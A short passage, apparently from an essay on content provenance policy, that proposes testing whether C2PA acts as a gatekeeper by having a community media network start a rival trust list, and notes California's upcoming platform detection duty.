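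To test whether C2PA is a gatekeeper, somebody has to try to bypass it. A community media network could start its own trust list with security checks as good as C2PA's and ask platforms to accept it. If they refused, C2PA's position would rest on its head start. California's detection duty for platforms begins in January 2027, and their choice of which signatures to display will be the first large-scale test.
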